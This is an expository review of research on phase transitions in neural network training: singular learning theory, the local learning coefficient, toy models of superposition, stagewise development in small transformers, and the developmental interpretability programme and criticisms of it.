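Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict when transitions happen. He borrowed an idea from the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions, that the time to a transition depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada first trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53. Of these, 168 went from memorising their training examples to solving new ones. The times to this transition showed the expected trend, but the fit was weak.

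The same test on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive. The trend ran in the opposite direction, and it reversed when Lakkapragada detected the transitions with a simpler method. This result has little bearing on the antecedent hypothesis, which does not concern timing. The test also used the difference in free energy between the two ends of a transition, while reaction rates in chemistry depend on the height of the barrier between them. Lakkapragada leaves finding a way to estimate such barriers to future work.

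Other researchers have looked for the predicted rise of λ in larger networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* trained a network to move a mouse to cheese in a grid, with the cheese placed in the top-left corner more often than elsewhere. The network first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329 over these three stages. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* uses the same trade-off to explain why small transformers first learn a general method of regression, which is simpler but less accurate on their training tasks, and later replace it with one specialised to those tasks.

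These results fit the hypothesis, but a rise in λ is weak evidence for it. In the toy model, every additional corner raises λ, so any process that adds features one at a time will tend to lower the loss and raise λ together, even if the posterior plays no role. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is such a process, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists it as a separate explanation of sudden transitions. The review also warns that the loss can change sharply without an abrupt change in any single component. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the Bayesian approach and theories of training dynamics as different sets of tools for the same goal, and predicts that each will benefit from the other.

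The Bayesian account would add more if it predicted something that the dynamical one doesn't. One candidate is the order of critical sizes, but this depends on the prior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* notes that changing the prior can delay or remove a Bayesian transition. For the pentagon and hexagon, halving the prior's standard deviation raises the predicted critical size from 601 to about 1,040, and doubling it lowers the size to about 485. Neither change would affect a training run, because plain gradient descent has no prior. A fair test has to fix the prior before comparing the posterior with training.

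A refutation would need a jump between two minima in which both the loss and the true λ fall, with no constant term large enough to create a crossing at a meaningful n. A slow fall in λ during a plateau doesn't count. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* reports such a fall in every run, late in the last stage, while the network's behaviour hardly changed.

The step from 4⁺ to the pentagon is the best candidate for such a jump. Sampling from the posterior at a few hundred data points could show whether 4⁺ is ever more probable than the pentagon. If it never is, the most common transition in the published runs is a counterexample.

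## From the toy model to developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability is an attempt to understand a trained network through the stages in which its structure formed. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) set out the research programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, after a meeting of researchers in singular learning theory and AI alignment. Their two main motivating examples were the toy model of superposition and the appearance of induction heads in language models. Most interpretability research analyses a finished network. Hoogland and colleagues instead want to find each point in training where the structure changes and work out what the change added, building up an understanding of the final network step by step. They compare this to developmental biology, which explains an organism by how it develops from an embryo.

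Hoogland and colleagues assume that enough structure, though not necessarily all of it, forms in phase transitions to make them a useful guide. They also conjecture that most of the sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions in the Bayesian sense. They want to detect when a structural change happens, trace it to a subset of the weights and relate it to the structure already there. That would tell other researchers when and where to look. At best, it would let them stop a training run before a dangerous capability formed.

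They also listed four ways the programme could fail. Most structure might form gradually, without distinct transitions. Transitions might be too frequent to sort through. Each transition might involve most of the network, which researchers would have to reinterpret every time. Or the structures might form in clean transitions but not fit together into an explanation of the whole network.

### What the toy model could check

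In the toy model with two hidden dimensions, researchers can check a claimed stage in three ways. The exact formula gives the height of each plateau, a plot of the columns and biases shows which features the model reproduces, and the exact local learning coefficient λ is known for the pentagon and hexagon. These checks can show whether a jump in the estimated λ marks a real change in structure, and in the eight published runs with transitions, it did. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues stress that the estimator wasn't designed for the toy model, so in principle researchers can use it on any network, including a large language model.

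The toy model results are less conclusive about the Bayesian conjecture. With six features, the one Bayesian transition that sampling clearly confirmed never occurred in training, although *Towards Developmental Interpretability* describes the relationship between training transitions and Bayesian ones as "verified by hand" for the toy model.

Daniel Murfet, who worked on both the programme and the toy-model paper, suggested in a comment on the 2023 post that the loss lags behind a transition and that λ seems to reveal it earlier. The published toy-model curves are too smooth to confirm this.

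### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the method on networks whose structure they didn't know in advance. An accompanying post, *Stagewise development in neural networks*, presents the work as the follow-up to the toy-model paper. Transformers are the architecture behind current language models, and their attention heads let each position in a sequence draw on earlier positions.

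One of the two models was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each of its input sequences contained examples of the form y = t · x plus noise, with a new hidden vector t for every sequence, and the model had to predict the next y. Doing this well required inferring t from the earlier examples in the sequence, an ability known as in-context learning.

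Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using the curve of estimated λ. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the step number, and put a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. So λ changes during each stage and pauses briefly at the boundaries. The toy model has the opposite pattern, with long plateaus and short changes.

The language model went through five stages.

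| Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | To predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | To use position and common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing identified |

The last column comes from measurements that don't involve λ. At the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were close to the pair frequencies in the training text, with a cross-entropy 0.3 above the lowest possible value. To test the use of position, Hoogland and colleagues set the model's position information to zero, which began to hurt its predictions in the second stage. For the later stages, they measured which tokens the attention heads attended to. A previous-token head attends to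 the token just before the current one. An induction head uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Once these heads had formed, the model predicted tokens late in a text much better than tokens near the beginning.

The regression model also had five stages.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
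| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learned to answer zero, the best guess without context |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | It got worse still on those inputs |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing identified |

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, for five runs of each model, and found the same stages, except that the language model's last stage split further in three runs. Measures of curvature were much worse than λ at detecting stage boundaries, missing three of the four in the regression model.

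The agreement between λ and the other measurements is encouraging but not conclusive. Hoogland and colleagues found the stages first and then searched for changes that coincided with them, and so much changes during training that such a search has a good chance of finding something. The stage boundaries also depend on how much the curve is smoothed, how far apart the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) are, and how flat the curve has to be to count as a pause. A stricter test would fix these choices on one model and then predict when a known structure forms in another.

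The estimates also describe a wide region around the weights, as they do in the toy model. For the language model, the estimator multiplied the sampler's average excess loss by 100/log 100, or about 21.7. The total rise in λ of about 58 therefore means that the average excess loss grew by about 2.7, which is more than the model's own loss fell after the first stage.

The whole-network λ doesn't show which part of the network has changed, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured λ for individual components of a two-layer transformer in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their curves show the attention heads gradually differentiating and specialising.

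### Hidden stages and falling λ

The loss curve is enough to show when something has happened in the toy model, but it doesn't clearly show the stage boundaries in the language model. Structure can also start to form before it affects the output. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same directions during the second stage, before either the model's predictions or its attention patterns showed it. This partly answers a commenter on the 2023 post who asked whether researchers could tell that a structure was coming before its transition. There was an early sign in this case, but the researchers knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished circuit.

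In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that shallow transformers learning algorithmic tasks often develop an interpretable partial solution during a long plateau. Similarly, a new column may be growing on a toy-model plateau even though the model can't yet reproduce the column's feature.

A smooth fall in the loss can hide changes too. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a language model trained with one kind of attention structure suppressed had a smooth validation loss, but its performance on phrases of different lengths improved in a series of breakthroughs. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) look for such changes without choosing the skills beforehand. Their method splits each change in the loss by the direction in which the weights moved, then groups the examples whose losses changed together.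 In arithmetic and English text, the groups corresponded to recognisable skills. These results support the idea that a smooth loss can be a sum of jumps, but they concern what a model can do, not how it arranges its features.

The falling λ is harder to reconcile with the toy model, where the estimate rose at every published transition. In the regression transformer, it fell by more than 56 over two stages. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation partly explains the fall. It multiplies each coordinate of the model's internal activations by a learned weight, and many of these weights went to zero in the final layer. Parameters that affect the output only through those coordinates can then change without affecting the loss.

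Training created these unused parameters, whereas in the toy model it removed the dead corners, which have the same effect. The loss was also falling slowly, so the Bayesian trade-off doesn't explain why the model reached the earlier solution first. Saddle-to-saddle theory doesn't explain this order either, because it describes solutions of increasing complexity. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem.

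### A general method that gives way to a special one

The toy model also has no good counterpart for an ability that a network acquires and then loses. Liam Carroll and colleagues studied such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. The task was again regression, but they trained each model with a fixed set of M hidden vectors, where M ranged from 1 to 32,768. They also trained one model with an unlimited supply of hidden vectors.

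Two methods solve this task well. Ridge regression estimates the hidden vector from the examples in the sequence and works for vectors the model has never seen. A specialised method compares the examples with the M training vectors and averages those vectors, weighted by how well each one fits. It is more accurate on the training distribution but fails on new vectors.

With M between 16 and 128, the models first approached ridge regression and then moved to the specialised method. Their loss on new vectors fell and then rose, while they kept improving at the training task. With smaller M, they moved more directly to the specialised method. With M at 362 or above, they approached ridge regression and stayed there.

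As a separate check, Carroll and colleagues recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences, which gave 8,192 numbers per checkpoint, and looked for the main directions of variation across all the runs. The second direction corresponded to the difference between the two methods, although the calculation used no information about either method. When the runs are plotted along the first two directions, those with intermediate M bend towards ridge regression before turning away. These two directions together explain only 27.5% of the variation.

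Carroll and colleagues estimated λ only for fully trained models, not over the course of training, and used the models with large M to represent ridge regression. The estimate for specialised models rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the detour began, which fits the Bayesian trade-off between loss and λ. However, the estimate stopped rising above M = 32, which they hadn't expected. The trade-off also predicts that every model with a finite M should eventually leave ridge regression, but those with large M didn't. These models may have needed more training or more capacity, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning here.

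When a square turns into a pentagon, the toy model also becomes less accurate on its first four features. Its training loss includes that drop in accuracy, whereas the transformer loses an ability that its training loss never measured.

### Following features across checkpoints

None of these experiments tracks individual features. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this for two Pythia language models with a crosscoder, a network that learns to describe a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Their crosscoder uses the same features for 32 training snapshots but gives each feature a separate direction and length in each snapshot. Some features were present at random initialization and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually. *The Birth of Knowledge*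 (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports that features in several subject areas emerged at clear points in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features that changed from detecting single tokens to detecting groups of words, even after accuracy had levelled off. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a similar method to the weights that turn a model's final activations into predictions, so it can follow a feature while its direction, strength and set of tokens change.

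A crosscoder can in principle detect a change of geometry, because it gives the angles between features at each snapshot. Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions before it. All the features could have rotated together without changing their arrangement. But the sum of the features' dimensionalities, calculated with the toy-model formula, fell and then rose around the same time, which a common rotation can't explain. In the smaller model, the sum ended at about 70% of the 768 available dimensions, shared among 98,304 dictionary features. At most about 1,300 of them could have a dimensionality of 2/5 or more, the value for features arranged in a pentagon, so nearly all of them must be more crowded than that. The late snapshots are about 14,000 steps apart, too far to distinguish a jump from a change over several thousand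 steps. The features are also the crosscoder's estimates, and a dictionary of a different size would give different totals.

The evidence is clearer when researchers know which geometry to look for. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. The model learned to represent the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve. This curve formed in a phase change, just as the predictions became accurate. Removing the directions that contained the curve had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape. The loss also briefly curved downwards in one direction, as it does at a saddle, and smaller starting weights delayed the phase change. Both observations match the theory of small networks, although the structure is a curve rather than a polygon.

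### The dispute over large models

There are good reasons to doubt that we can learn much about a large model from the stages of a toy one. The polygons form when a few features compete for a plane, usually with only one active at a time. Guo and colleagues did not need polygons to describe their larger toy models, and the features in Pythia are mostly too crowded to form them. If many features also appear gradually, the programme's first failure condition may be partly met.

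Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the 2023 post and considers the programme one of the most interesting in alignment, isn't convinced that phase transitions should be at its centre, because singular learning theory might explain why networks generalise whether or not transitions occur. Kosoy also points out that the theory doesn't yet link ideal Bayesian inference to gradient descent or explain why particular network architectures work so well. Recent descriptions of the field are broader. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents phase transitions as only one of several ways to organise the study of development.

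One reply is that sudden changes matter for safety even if they are rare. John Wentworth argued in the same discussion that people can watch and extrapolate a model's behaviour while it changes slowly, but that extrapolation fails at a phase transition. *Position* (2026) argues more generally for studying training, because an explanation of one finished model applies only to that set of weights, while an account of the training process can apply to every model it produces and shows where to intervene.

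These are good arguments for studying how large models develop, but they don't depend on the toy model's geometry. The toy model is more directly useful for testing tools. A method that misses the change from a square to a pentagon, or gives the wrong λ for a hexagon, is hard to trust on a network where nobody knows the answer. Passing the test is weaker evidence about a method than failing it, since λ behaved differently in the transformers.

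Hoogland and colleagues describe their transformer results as suggestive and call for experiments that test whether degeneracy and structure are causally connected. One such experiment would prevent the previous-token heads from forming and check whether the fall in λ between steps 6,500 and 8,500 disappears.
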